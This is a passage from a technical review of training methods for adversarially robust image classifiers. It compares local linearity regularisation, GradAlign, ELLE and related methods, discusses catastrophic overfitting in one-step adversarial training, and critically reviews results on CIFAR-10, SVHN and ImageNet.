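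An attack searches for a high loss, while LLR searches for the largest gap between the loss and its linear prediction, in either direction. On the two-pixel loss 0.2a + b − 3ab, a search that starts at (0.5, 0.5) ends at FGSM's corner, (1, 1). The linear prediction there is 1.2 higher than the loss at the clean image, but the actual loss is 1.8 lower, a gap of 3. Because the loss is low at this corner, one-step adversarial training would not penalise the curvature. With the weights that Qin and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, LLR adds a penalty of 4 × 3 + 3 × 1.2 = 15.6.

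This helps answer a question from a referee in the published NeurIPS (2019) reviews of the paper, who asked why minimising an upper bound on the change in loss should work better than minimising the worst-case loss, as PGD training does. With a perfect attack, it might not. With a weak attack, the network can lower its training loss by making the attack miss the worst-case point, and LLR penalises this. LLR's own search can also miss the worst point, so this is a reason to expect an improvement but doesn't guarantee one.

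Another referee could not follow the logic of the linear term. Proposition 4.1 involves the linear term for every perturbation in the box, so the natural penalty would be on the length of the whole gradient. LLR instead evaluates the linear term only at δ*, where the linear approximation is least accurate. For the loss a + b + 3(a − b)², whose curvature CURE's penalty misses completely, LLR's search reaches (1, −1) or (−1, 1) from almost any random start and finds an error of 12. The linear term is zero at both of those corners, although it is 2 at (1, 1). The penalty on γ still limits the slope to some extent, because the loss can never be negative.

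### Weights, softplus and batch normalisation

Qin and colleagues chose the weights by trying a range of values. On CIFAR-10 they used A = 2, λ = 4 and μ = 3. On ImageNet they used A = 3, λ = 3 and μ = 6 at ε = 4/255, and raised μ to 9 at 16/255. The linear term's weight is smaller than γ's on CIFAR-10 and two or three times as large on ImageNet. They raised the radius gradually from zero early in training, over 15 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 20 epochs on ImageNet at 4/255.

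Qin and colleagues use softplus units, which output ln(1 + eᶻ) for an input z, instead of ReLU units. They chose softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, because the penalty assumes a smooth loss. In a ReLU network, the gradient g jumps at each kink. The weight update in step 4 has to differentiate g with respect to the weights, which ignores these jumps.

Batch normalisation shifts and rescales a layer's outputs using their mean and variance over the current batch, which differ slightly between clean and perturbed images. LLR uses the clean batch's statistics to compute ℓ(x), g and ℓ(x + δ). If it used the perturbed batch's statistics for ℓ(x + δ), the two losses would come from slightly different functions, and part of the measured error would not be due to curvature.

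### Results on CIFAR-10

Qin and colleagues compared LLR with adversarial training, CURE and TRADES, retraining all three baselines with the same architecture, softplus units and 110-epoch schedule as LLR. TRADES, from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), minimises the loss on the clean image plus a weighted penalty on the largest difference, within the ε-box, between the network's predictions for the clean and perturbed images.

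The LLR evaluation used three attacks on all 10,000 test images. The weakest was PGD-20. A stronger, untargeted attack took 200 Adam steps to raise the score of the leading wrong class relative to the correct one. The multi-targeted attack ran a separate search for every wrong class and succeeded if any search did. Both stronger attacks used 20 random restarts.

Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, explain why the separate searches help. An untargeted attack may move towards a wrong class that cannot get the highest score anywhere in the box, and so miss another that can. This happens even if every class score is exactly linear in the pixels. In a million trials on random linear classifiers with three classes, an untargeted attack with two restarts succeeded 96.16% of the time. The multi-targeted attack always succeeds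 on such a classifier if a fooling perturbation exists. It also reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network to 44.03%, almost exactly the figure AutoAttack later gave.

The results for a WideResNet-40-8 at ε = 8/255 were as follows.

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | Untargeted | Multi-targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.27% | 57.94% | 55.26% | 49.79% |
| TRADES | 88.11% | 53.03% | 51.65% | 50.53% |
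| CURE | 84.45% | 49.41% | 47.69% | 45.51% |
| LLR | 86.28% | 56.44% | 54.95% | 52.81% |

LLR has the highest robust accuracy only under the strongest attack, where it leads TRADES by 2.3 points and adversarial training by 3.0. Adversarial training is slightly ahead under the other two attacks. The methods rank in the same order under the multi-targeted attack on the smaller WideResNet-28-8, with robust accuracies of 51.13% for LLR, 49.48% for TRADES, 48.79% for adversarial training and 45.43% for CURE.

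Qin and colleagues emphasise how little accuracy LLR loses as the attack gets stronger. In the table, it loses 3.6 points between PGD-20 and the multi-targeted attack, while adversarial training loses 8.2. They suggest this larger drop may mean that standard adversarial training involves some gradient masking, but the evidence is weak. Most of the drop comes from switching from the untargeted to the multi-targeted attack, and Gowal and colleagues' experiment shows that these attacks can differ even on a linear classifier. TRADES, which has no linearity penalty, loses only 2.5 points.

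The CURE row compares methods trained with the same network, activation and schedule, a control that the original CURE experiments lacked. CURE is 8.5 points behind adversarial training under PGD-20 and 4.3 points behind under the multi-targeted attack. Its original shortfall might have come from its short fine-tuning run, but a shortfall remains after a full-length schedule. The new recipe did help CURE a great deal, since the published CURE network had only 37.57% under the multi-targeted attack. Qin and colleagues attribute the gains of their retrained baselines mostly to the learning-rate schedule. Softplus probably contributed as well, since adversarial training on the WideResNet-40-8 reached 46.89% with ReLU and 49.79% with softplus, although TRADES gained nothing from the switch.

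### Was the TRADES baseline fair?

A NeurIPS referee doubted the comparison with TRADES, and stayed sceptical after reading the authors' reply. The retrained TRADES networks had clean accuracies of about 87% to 88%, while well-trained ones usually have 84% to 85%. TRADES has a weight that trades clean accuracy for robustness, so the referee suspected that Qin and colleagues had set it too low to get the most robustness.

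*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* shows how much this weight affects accuracy. With a weight of 1, a WideResNet-34-10 had a clean accuracy of 88.64% and a PGD-20 accuracy of 49.14% at ε = 0.031. With a weight of 6, clean accuracy fell to 84.92% and PGD-20 accuracy rose to 56.61%. The clean accuracy of the retrained networks is closer to the result for a weight of 1.

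Qin and colleagues also attacked the TRADES developers' published network and found 52.58% accuracy under the multi-targeted attack. LLR's best figure is 0.23 points higher, or 23 test images, and the two networks have different architectures. The abstract's claim that LLR matches the state of the art on CIFAR-10 is fair, but the 2.3-point lead over the retrained TRADES probably overstates LLR's advantage.

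### Results on ImageNet

Qin and colleagues trained ResNet-152 networks on ImageNet and attacked them on the first 1,000 test images. The baselines were adversarial training with 30 PGD steps and Xie and colleagues' adversarially trained network with feature-denoising layers. Qin and colleagues left out TRADES because they couldn't get competitive results with it there.

| Radius and training | Inner steps | Clean | Untargeted attack |
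|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255, adversarial training | 30 | 69.2% | 39.7% |
| 4/255, denoising network | 30 | 69.7% | 38.9% |
| 4/255, LLR | 2 | 72.7% | 47.0% |
| 16/255, adversarial training | 30 | 64.1% | 6.3% |
| 16/255, denoising network | 30 | 66.8% | 7.5% |
| 16/255, LLR | 10 | 51.2% | 6.1% |

At 4/255, LLR is more accurate on both clean and attacked images. With 1,000 images, each robust accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain a lead of 7.3 points. Qin and colleagues did not run the multi-targeted attack here because it would need a search for each of the thousand labels, which they say could take days on 50 graphics cards. Leaving it out probably did not favour LLR, because on CIFAR-10 that attack lowered the accuracy of adversarial training more than that of LLR.

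At 16/255, LLR is no more robust than adversarial training, and its clean accuracy is about 13 points lower. Attacks towards a randomly chosen wrong class also succeed slightly more often against LLR (43.8% versus 40.0%). Qin and colleagues suspect that the radius is too large for the task to make sense. Their attacked images appear to contain parts of objects from other classes, and in one picture of a bobsled the attack removed the curb beside the track.

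The training recipe may also be a cause. Qin and colleagues report that they raised the radius from 0 to 16/255 over 90 epochs but trained for only 55. If both numbers are right and the increase was steady, training ended at a radius of about 10/255, and the network never trained at the test radius.

### What each part of the penalty contributes

LLR's lead over adversarial training and TRADES seems to come mostly from its linear term. On CIFAR-10 with the WideResNet-28-8, Qin and colleagues got 49.38% robust accuracy with the penalty on γ alone, close to their retrained adversarial training (48.79%) and TRADES (49.48%). This was still about four points above CURE (45.43%). Searching for the worst point therefore seems to work better than using CURE's single direction, although the two penalties also measure different quantities.

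On ImageNet, penalising nonlinearity through γ alone gave 41.3%, which is 1.6 points above adversarial training and within sampling error. The linear term, which penalises the slope, supplied the remaining 5.7 points of LLR's lead. It also raised clean accuracy by 2.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 on ImageNet, which is surprising for an additional constraint.

In the other ablation, Qin and colleagues trained WideResNet-28-8 networks on CIFAR-10 with one or two inner steps, using either adversarial training or LLR without its linear term.

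| Training | Clean | Multi-targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, 1 step | 88.45% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, 2 steps | 76.63% | 0.0% |
| LLR, 1 step | 93.03% | 1.6% |
| LLR, 2 steps | 90.46% | 44.5% |

Two-step LLR gave values of γ on the test set similar to those from 20-step adversarial training, while two-step adversarial training gave much larger ones. This is the paper's best evidence that penalising γ can replace attack steps. But LLR with a single step left the network with almost no robustness. A one-step search can miss the curvature it is meant to penalise, just as a one-step attack can miss points of high loss.

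The ten-step version of LLR with γ alone was 4.9 points more robust than the two-step version, but its clean accuracy was 5.7 points lower.

### How much faster is LLR?

The claimed fivefold speed-up comes from training on ImageNet with perturbations of up to 4/255. On 128 TPUv3 chips, 110 epochs took 7 hours with LLR and 36 hours with adversarial training. Qin and colleagues used 2 inner steps for LLR and 30 for adversarial training.

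These times are consistent with a rough count of forward-backward passes through the network. Thirty-step adversarial training takes 31 passes per batch, 30 for the attack and one for the weight update. If 31 passes per batch take 36 hours, then 7 hours allow about 6 per batch. LLR uses one pass for the clean gradient and two for the search, which leaves the equivalent of about three passes for a weight update that requires double backpropagation.

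Adversarial training with five steps would take the same six units, so LLR's speed-up depends on whether adversarial training needs 30 steps. On CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues' own networks were almost as robust with 4 steps as with 16. Later results suggest that a few steps can also be enough on ImageNet, although Qin and colleagues write that effective adversarial training there often needs many steps to avoid gradient masking. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at 4/255 with FGSM alone, and it reached 30.6% robust accuracy without any collapse. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin Transformer with three steps, and it reached about 56% under AutoAttack. Their training also reduced the average value of ELLE's linearity measure to about 0.000008, from 0.0036 for ordinary training. Differences in architecture and attack rule out a direct comparison with LLR's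 47.0%, but both experiments used far fewer than 30 steps. A five-step baseline on the ResNet-152 would have shown whether the 30 steps were necessary.

There is no reason to expect LLR to save computation on CIFAR-10. Qin and colleagues trained it with 10 inner steps on the WideResNet-28-8 and 15 on the WideResNet-40-8, and they report no training times. By the count above, LLR with ten steps takes about 14 units per batch, while ten-step adversarial training takes 11. Andriushchenko and Flammarion say LLR takes about as much computation as PGD training, which is right for these CIFAR-10 networks but an overestimate for the two-step ImageNet one. ELLE later removed both the search and the double backpropagation, but Teymourian and colleagues, who ran it with a penalty weight of 1,000, warn that setting the penalty too high can make the network's weights overflow.

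### The dispute over two-step adversarial training

The case for LLR also rests on the failure of two-step adversarial training, which had 0% robust accuracy in Qin and colleagues' experiments. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not confirm that failure. They trained a smaller network, a PreActResNet-18, against two-step PGD on CIFAR-10 at the same radius. Over five runs, it averaged 48.43% robust accuracy under a 50-step attack with ten restarts, compared with 50.04% for ten-step training.

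They offer several likely reasons for the difference. Their learning-rate schedule is short and cyclical, which can act like early stopping before a collapse. They use the sign of the gradient for each attack step, while Qin and colleagues use Adam. Step size also matters. Their best version starts at the clean image and takes two steps of ε/2, and adding a random start without lengthening the steps lowered robust accuracy to 45.06%.

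The Adam settings could explain a good deal. Qin and colleagues give a step size of 0.1 for training, and the ε-box at 8/255 is about 0.063 wide if pixels run from 0 to 1. Adam's first step moves every pixel by about the full step size, so it ends at a corner from any starting point. If a pixel's gradient then reverses with the same magnitude, the second step with Adam's default decay rates moves that pixel back by only about 0.005, a sixth of ε, because Adam averages the new gradient with the old one. If the two-step baseline used these settings, it was in many cases little better than a one-step attack.

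Andriushchenko and Flammarion also argue that their two-step PGD training beats two-step LLR, with 48.43% accuracy under attack compared with 44.50%, despite using a smaller network. This is less certain because the two figures come from different attacks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion estimate from Mądry and colleagues' public CIFAR-10 challenge that the attacks differ by only about one point, but Qin and colleagues' retrained adversarial networks lost more than five points between the untargeted and the multi-targeted attack. A similar loss would put the two-step PGD network at about 43%, just below LLR. The LLR network also classified 90.46% of clean images correctly, compared with 82.15% for the PGD network, and lacked the linear term that helped LLR elsewhere.

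Two-step PGD training can still fail at a larger radius in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's setup. At ε = 16/255, it averaged 9.92% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 14 points, while ten-step training reached 33.24%.

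## How one-step adversarial training loses local linearity

One-step adversarial training fails at smaller perturbation radii than two-step training. The failure is a sudden collapse in robustness, which Wong, Rice and Kolter named catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free* (2020). Andriushchenko and Flammarion linked this collapse to a loss of local linearity and designed GradAlign to prevent it. Later groups have tried to prevent it with less computation.

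### The collapse

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at ε = 8/255 and tracked it on the test set. Around epoch 23, three values changed within about one epoch:

| Measured on the test set | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the average loss under FGSM, so one step found nearly the worst point in the box. Afterwards, the gradients at an image and at a randomly perturbed copy were almost at right angles, and the FGSM and PGD perturbations had little in common. Training against ten-step PGD lowered the alignment between these gradients only gradually. Local linearity also starts to decline slightly before robustness does. In a run by Teymourian and colleagues, gradient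 alignment began to fall about 50 weight updates before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly separated.

Whether the collapse occurs depends on the radius and the dataset. FGSM training does about as well as the alternatives at radii up to 6/255 on CIFAR-10 and up to 4/255 on SVHN. On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse at 2/255 or 4/255.

Results on ImageNet at 6/255 conflict. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that plain FGSM training reached 20.6% robust accuracy, while FGSM training from a random start collapsed after three epochs and ended at 0.1%. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (Mehouachi and Jabari, 2025) reproduces opposite results from de Jorge and colleagues, with 0.08% for plain FGSM and 16.49% with a random start. The training recipes differed, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion lacked the resources to repeat their ImageNet runs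 with other random seeds, so which method collapsed may have been due to chance.

Stopping training just before the collapse preserves some robustness. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, FGSM training with early stopping kept 36.35% accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's robust accuracies below use the same attack unless stated otherwise. Ten-step PGD training reaches about 50%. Early stopping also often reduces clean accuracy substantially.

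### Why a random start helps

Wong and colleagues proposed starting FGSM from a random point in the ε-box. With noise η whose entries are uniform between −ε and ε, the perturbation is

δ = Π( η + α · sign(gradient at x + η) ),

where Π clips each entry to the range from −ε to ε. They recommended a step α of 1.25ε. On CIFAR-10, this extends the range of radii at which one-step training works from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy is again 0%.

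Wong and colleagues suggested that the noise helps because it lets the training images come from the whole box, not only its corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running ten-step PGD training and moving every finished perturbation to a corner of the box. Robust accuracy at 8/255 was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary ten-step training and 0.00% for FGSM. Training on corners alone is therefore good enough if the attack finds the right corners.

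Their own explanation is that the random start shortens the perturbation. Lemma 1 of their paper gives the average Euclidean length of δ as at most

√d · √( ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε) ).

The change to a pixel with a positive gradient entry starts at a uniformly random value between −ε and ε, then rises by α and is capped at ε. At α = 1.25ε, 62.5% of such pixels end at the cap, and the rest end up spread evenly between 0.25ε and ε. The average squared change is 0.79ε², so the root-mean-square change is about 0.89ε. At ε = 8/255, this is 7.1/255, whereas FGSM would change every pixel by the full 8/255.

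The proof assumes the noise is uniform whatever the sign of the gradient, which is exact only if the noise does not affect that sign. With a one-pixel input and a bowl-shaped loss, the gradient points away from the centre, so each random start moves further out. With α = 1.25ε, every start ends at the edge of the allowed range, and the perturbation is no shorter than FGSM's. With thousands of pixels, the noise in one pixel rarely determines the sign of that pixel's gradient, so the formula should be close.

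A shorter perturbation makes FGSM more accurate because the curvature term in the loss grows with the square of the length. Shortening the perturbation to 0.89 of its length removes about 21% of that term. Andriushchenko and Flammarion checked that this also holds for ReLU networks, where the second-order formula does not strictly apply. They took perturbations at corners of the box and set the change to zero for some pixels, which shortens the perturbation without altering its largest entry. The error of the linear approximation depended strongly on the length, and more so along the FGSM direction than along random ones.

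If the length of the perturbation is what matters, FGSM with a shorter step should work as well as FGSM with a random start. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with a step of 7/255 and no noise, and tested at 8/255. With early stopping, robust accuracy averaged 45.35% over five runs, against 45.60% with the random start and 36.35% for FGSM with the full step. Without early stopping, a shorter step and no noise also let training succeed at larger radii than before. However, training then covers only a smaller box, so the network is less robust at the full radius than one trained with PGD.

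Later work shows that perturbation length cannot be the whole explanation. In 2022, de Jorge and colleagues introduced N-FGSM, which draws stronger noise than Wong and colleagues did and does not clip the resulting perturbation. Its perturbations should therefore be longer than FGSM's. Yet in Mehouachi and Jabari's experiments, N-FGSM kept 25.11% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, while the clipped random start had none.

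### How a single filter can destroy alignment

Catastrophic overfitting also occurs in networks small enough to search for its source. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used FGSM at 10/255 on CIFAR-10 to train a network with one convolutional layer of four 3 × 3 filters, a ReLU and one fully connected layer. It collapsed around epoch 6 with the same symptoms as the ResNet-18. One of the four filters had become a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that compares a pixel with its neighbours. The weights of this filter and its outgoing connections kept growing, while those of the other filters did not. Setting the filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse.

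A Laplace filter is very sensitive to noise. With weight 8 on the central pixel and −1 on each of the eight neighbours, its response to a patch of uniform brightness is zero, but random noise of up to 10/255 per pixel typically shifts the response by about 49/255. A filter with nine weights of 1 has a response of 1152/255 on a patch of brightness 128/255, and the same noise shifts it by only about 17/255. The noise therefore largely determines whether the Laplace filter's ReLU switches on, but hardly affects whether the second filter's does.

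The switching of the ReLU then determines the gradient. In a network with one filter, the gradient is the sum of copies of that filter, one at every image patch where the ReLU is on. If all outgoing weights have the same size and the patches do not overlap, the cosine between the clean and the noisy gradient is

(patches on in both images) / √( patches on in the clean image × patches on in the noisy image ).

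In the trained network, the Laplace filter's response plus its bias was negative on most clean patches, so few units were on, and noise switched on nearly half of all units. For example, with 100 patches, if 4 units are on in the clean image, 50 in the noisy image and 2 in both, the cosine is 2/√(4 × 50) ≈ 0.14.

In a second lemma, which explains why FGSM training works at first, Andriushchenko and Flammarion prove that a one-layer network with random initial weights and many filters and patches has an alignment of at least 0.5 at any radius. A filter that is on for a clean patch has a positive response, and the noise is as likely to raise this response as to lower it, so the filter stays on at least half the time. When ε is small compared with the brightness of the patch, the noise rarely switches filters on or off, and the bound is close to 1. Their ResNet-18 started with an alignment of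 0.85. Misalignment has to come from training, and in the small network it came from a filter that learned to respond to noise.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find particular filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks, so the Laplace filter shows one way it can happen. *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) also used a simple network and concluded that high local linearity might be sufficient to prevent the collapse but is not necessary.

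### GradAlign

In deep networks no single filter was responsible, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion penalised gradient misalignment directly. Their method, GradAlign, adds a penalty of λ times one minus the gradient alignment to the training loss on FGSM images. Gradient alignment depends only on the gradients' directions, so a network cannot reduce this penalty just by shrinking its gradients, as it can with CURE's penalty.

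For the same reason, GradAlign does not make a steep loss flatter; training on FGSM images does that. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained on clean images with the penalty alone, robustness did not improve significantly. CURE does produce robustness without attacked images, probably because its penalty also shrinks the gradients. GradAlign is meant to keep the one-step attack accurate so that training on FGSM images continues to work.

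They compared GradAlign with CURE's penalty and with a penalty on the squared length of the gradient, adding each to FGSM training. The table gives averages over five CIFAR-10 runs with a ResNet-18, without early stopping.

| Training | Clean, 8/255 | Robust, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | Robust, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.16% | 0.02% | 73.76% | 0.00% |
| FGSM, random start | 84.32% | 45.10% | 72.18% | 0.00% |
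| FGSM + gradient length | 77.47% | 46.69% | 56.44% | 13.64% |
| FGSM + CURE | 80.20% | 47.25% | 62.39% | 25.38% |
| FGSM + GradAlign | 81.00% | 47.58% | 58.46% | 28.88% |
| Two-step PGD + GradAlign | 81.16% | 47.76% | 61.38% | 29.80% |
| Ten-step PGD | 81.88% | 50.04% | 60.28% | 33.24% |

At 8/255, all three penalties prevented the collapse, and their robust accuracies were within one point of each other. At 16/255, the penalty on gradient length was unstable, with a standard deviation of 11 points between runs. CURE was stable, and its robust accuracy was 3.5 points lower than GradAlign's, but its clean accuracy was about four points higher. Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute GradAlign's advantage to its independence from gradient size. They got similar results when they replaced GradAlign's random point with the FGSM point, so the choice of point did not cause the difference.

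GradAlign trails ten-step PGD training by 2.5 points at 8/255 and by 4.4 points at 16/255. The gap is much wider on SVHN, where GradAlign reached 42.08% at 8/255 and ten-step training reached 52.08%. At 12/255, GradAlign reached 24.04% and ten-step training 38.32%, while always guessing the most common digit would get 18.50%. Preventing the collapse is not enough to match multi-step training.

GradAlign also helps two-step PGD training, but only where that training collapses. It raised robust accuracy from 9.92% to 29.80% at 16/255 but made no real difference at 8/255, where two-step training is already stable. FGSM training with GradAlign did not collapse even at 32/255, although clean accuracy fell to 23%.

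The penalty weight λ has to grow with the radius. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used 0.2 at 8/255 and 2 at 16/255, with values in between for other radii. At 16/255, weights from 0.25 to 4 all gave at least 26% robust accuracy, while some runs with smaller weights collapsed. They chose the weights using test-set results, which probably favours GradAlign slightly.

Robust accuracy is lower under AutoAttack. At 8/255, it was 44.54% with GradAlign and 42.80% with the random start, drops of about three and two points respectively. Drops of this size are also typical of PGD-trained networks, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion take them as evidence against gradient masking. At 16/255, however, GradAlign's robust accuracy fell from 28.88% to 20.56%. They see the same tendency here, but a drop of more than eight points suggests that the PGD attack missed many adversarial examples at the larger radius.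 They give no AutoAttack figure for ten-step PGD training, so the true gap between it and GradAlign at 16/255 is unknown.

Even with the threefold slowdown from double backpropagation, GradAlign should take much less time than ten-step PGD, which needs 11 forward-backward passes per batch compared with two for FGSM. But in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025), training a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs on one graphics card took 3.02 hours with GradAlign and 2.34 hours with ten-step PGD. Differences in implementation may explain part of this discrepancy.

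### ELLE in training

ELLE's penalty uses only loss values, so it avoids double backpropagation. A variant, ELLE-A, also adapts the penalty weight during training. Abad Rocamora and colleagues report that this greatly improves performance, especially at large ε.

You and Lee tested ELLE-A on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 43.52%, against 43.34% for the random start alone and 45.75% for GradAlign. Training took 0.97 hours, about a third of GradAlign's time. At this radius, ELLE-A avoided most of GradAlign's extra computation but kept little of GradAlign's accuracy advantage over the random start. The comparison probably understates ELLE-A's value, because the random start still works at 8/255 and a linearity penalty matters most at radii where the random start fails.

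### A quadratic upper bound on the loss

You and Lee left the attack unchanged and replaced the loss that training minimises. Cross-entropy is a smooth function of the class scores z, and its second derivative with respect to the scores is at most ½ in any direction. If an attack changes the scores from z to z′, it follows that

ℓ(z′) ≤ ℓ(z) + (z′ − z)·(p − y) + ¼‖z′ − z‖²,

where p lists the predicted probabilities and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Training minimises the right-hand side. The vector p − y is the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores. Because it follows directly from the predictions, the method needs no double backpropagation, and the main extra work is running the clean images through the network.

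The three terms resemble those of LLR. The first is the clean loss, and the second is approximately the linear term δ·g. The third limits how far the attack can move the scores. Unlike LLR's nonlinearity term, it also penalises changes that are perfectly linear in the pixels.

A two-class example shows why this may help one-step training. Suppose the clean scores are 2 for the correct class and 0 for the other, which gives a loss of 0.13. If an attack swaps the scores, the true loss is 2.13 and the bound is 2.60. If a misleading gradient instead causes the attack to raise the correct score to 4 and lower the other to −2, the true loss is only 0.002, but the bound is still 1.65. Ordinary one-step training rewards a network for making FGSM land on such harmless points. The quadratic bound penalises the large change in scores, even though the network's answer has improved.

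Using the bound throughout training can lower clean accuracy too much, so You and Lee also tried a version that starts with the bound and gradually shifts to the ordinary adversarial loss. The table shows results for the version that uses the bound throughout, with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. It lists clean accuracy first, then accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Base method | Without the bound | With the bound | Hours without and with |
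|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 84.32% / 43.34% | 71.13% / 38.48% | 0.86 / 1.16 |
| N-FGSM | 81.21% / 45.17% | 80.76% / 47.00% | 0.58 / 0.70 |
| ELLE-A | 82.14% / 43.52% | 77.60% / 45.51% | 0.97 / 1.21 |
| GradAlign | 82.93% / 45.75% | 79.75% / 47.33% | 3.02 / 3.27 |
| Ten-step PGD | 81.53% / 48.33% | 80.24% / 49.91% | 2.34 / 2.64 |

In four of the five rows, the bound raises robust accuracy by 1.6 to 2.0 points and lowers clean accuracy by 0.5 to 4.5 points. N-FGSM with the bound comes within 1.3 points of ordinary ten-step PGD training in less than a third of the time. You and Lee also found that the bound generally reduced the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian, averaged over 1,000 test images, so the loss became flatter.

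The bound made training with a random start worse. You and Lee suggest that this attack often produces misleading examples, and that the bound then smooths the loss in the wrong places. This points to a limit of the method, which constrains the scores only at the point the attack reaches. Another possible explanation is that the checkpoint came from early in training, before a collapse, which would fit its low clean accuracy of 71.13%. For every method, You and Lee kept the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on validation images. Because of this selection rule, the table cannot show whether the bound prevents catastrophic overfitting.

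### Changing the norm of the attack

Mehouachi and Jabari changed the shape of the region that the training attack searches. They started from the fact that one-step training collapses in the ε-box but not when the perturbations have limited Euclidean length, although the Euclidean version gives less robustness inside the ε-box. The lᵖ norm of a perturbation, (|δ₁|ᵖ + … + |δ_d|ᵖ)^(1/p), connects the two cases. With p = 2 it is the Euclidean length, and as p grows it approaches the largest change to any pixel.

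Maximising the linear approximation of the loss over perturbations with an lᵖ norm of at most ε gives

δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ) · ( |gᵢ| / ‖g‖_q )^(q−1), with 1/p + 1/q = 1,

where ‖g‖_q is the l^q norm of the gradient. For p = ∞, q is 1, the last factor disappears and the formula is FGSM. For finite p, pixels with small gradient entries move less than the others. These are the pixels whose gradient sign is most likely to change nearby, so they are where FGSM's full step is least justified.

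The formula also shortens the step for every pixel value. If all gradient entries have the same size, each pixel value moves by ε/d^(1/p). With 3,072 pixel values, p = 32 and ε = 8/255, the step is 6.2/255. Part of the method's effect may therefore be the same effect Andriushchenko and Flammarion found when they cut FGSM's step to 7/255.

With a fixed p, Mehouachi and Jabari found a trade-off. Values of 32 and above gave better robustness at first but remained prone to collapse, while lower values were stable and less robust. They therefore let p depend on how concentrated the gradient is. Their measure is the participation ratio, which they adapted from quantum mechanics:

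PR₁ = ( ‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂ )².

The participation ratio of the input gradient g, PR₁ = (‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂)², measures how evenly the gradient is spread across the d input dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 image, it is 3,072 if all entries of the gradient have the same magnitude, and about 100 if 100 entries have equal magnitude and the rest are close to zero. The angle θ between the gradient and FGSM's step satisfies cos θ = √(PR₁/d). In the second case the cosine is about 0.18, because FGSM changes every entry by the same amount, including the many where the gradient is close to zero. Mehouachi and Jabari observed a sharp fall in PR₁ as catastrophic overfitting began.

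The adaptive rule sets

q = 1 + ( cos((1 − β)θ) / cos θ − 1 ) / ΔH.

Here β is a small constant, 0.01 for CIFAR-10. The entropy gap ΔH is the average of ln|gᵢ| weighted by |gᵢ|, minus its unweighted average. A more concentrated gradient has a larger θ, which raises q and lowers p. For a gradient with normally distributed entries, the rule gives p ≈ 143, and a typical pixel moves by about 7.6/255 at a radius of 8/255. The attack is then almost FGSM, and it differs more from FGSM only as the gradient becomes more concentrated. The rule uses only the gradient that FGSM already computes, so it adds little computation.

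The gains look large under PGD and much smaller under AutoAttack. The next table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with wide residual networks.

| Radius | lᵖ method, PGD | N-FGSM, PGD | lᵖ method, AutoAttack | N-FGSM, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 51.31% | 49.51% | 42.43% | 41.65% |
| 12/255 | 41.09% | 36.82% | 32.13% | 30.17% |
| 16/255 | 37.16% | 25.11% | 25.89% | 22.50% |

At 16/255, the lᵖ method's lead over N-FGSM shrinks from 12 points under PGD to 3.4 under AutoAttack. Mehouachi and Jabari describe the two evaluations as in strong agreement, but although both give the same ranking, they differ on the size of the lead. Switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowers the lᵖ method's accuracy by 11 points and N-FGSM's by 2.6, which suggests that the lᵖ-trained network's gradients make PGD somewhat less effective.

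The two evaluations may also describe different networks. Training with FGSM and a random start gives 0.00% accuracy under PGD at 8/255 but 35.77% under AutoAttack. The same network could hardly produce both results, because AutoAttack includes two versions of PGD. The AutoAttack results are also labeled with two different architectures. Separate training runs could explain the discrepancy, since training with a random start begins to collapse at a radius close to 8/255.

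For the other datasets, Mehouachi and Jabari report only PGD results. On SVHN at 12/255, the lᵖ method reached 36.88%, N-FGSM 26.17% and GradAlign 23.64%. On ImageNet at 6/255, the lᵖ method reached 19.79% and N-FGSM 17.12%. If AutoAttack lowered these figures as unevenly as it did on CIFAR-10, the lᵖ method would lose most of its lead on SVHN and might lose all of it on ImageNet.

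## Is lost linearity the cause of the collapse or a symptom?

The argument that lost linearity causes catastrophic overfitting rests on three claims: the loss becomes nonlinear before robustness falls, the nonlinearity makes the one-step attack miss adversarial examples, and keeping the loss nearly linear prevents the collapse. GradAlign's success supports the last claim, but its gradient penalty may also change other things in the network. Other proposed causes are the features a network learns, training images on which the attack lowers the loss instead of raising it, and a drift in the weights.

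### Which change comes first

In the run where Teymourian and colleagues saw gradient alignment fall before robustness, PertAlign began to fall at the same time as gradient alignment, near batch 3775. FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated near batch 3825, about an eighth of an epoch later at 128 images per batch.

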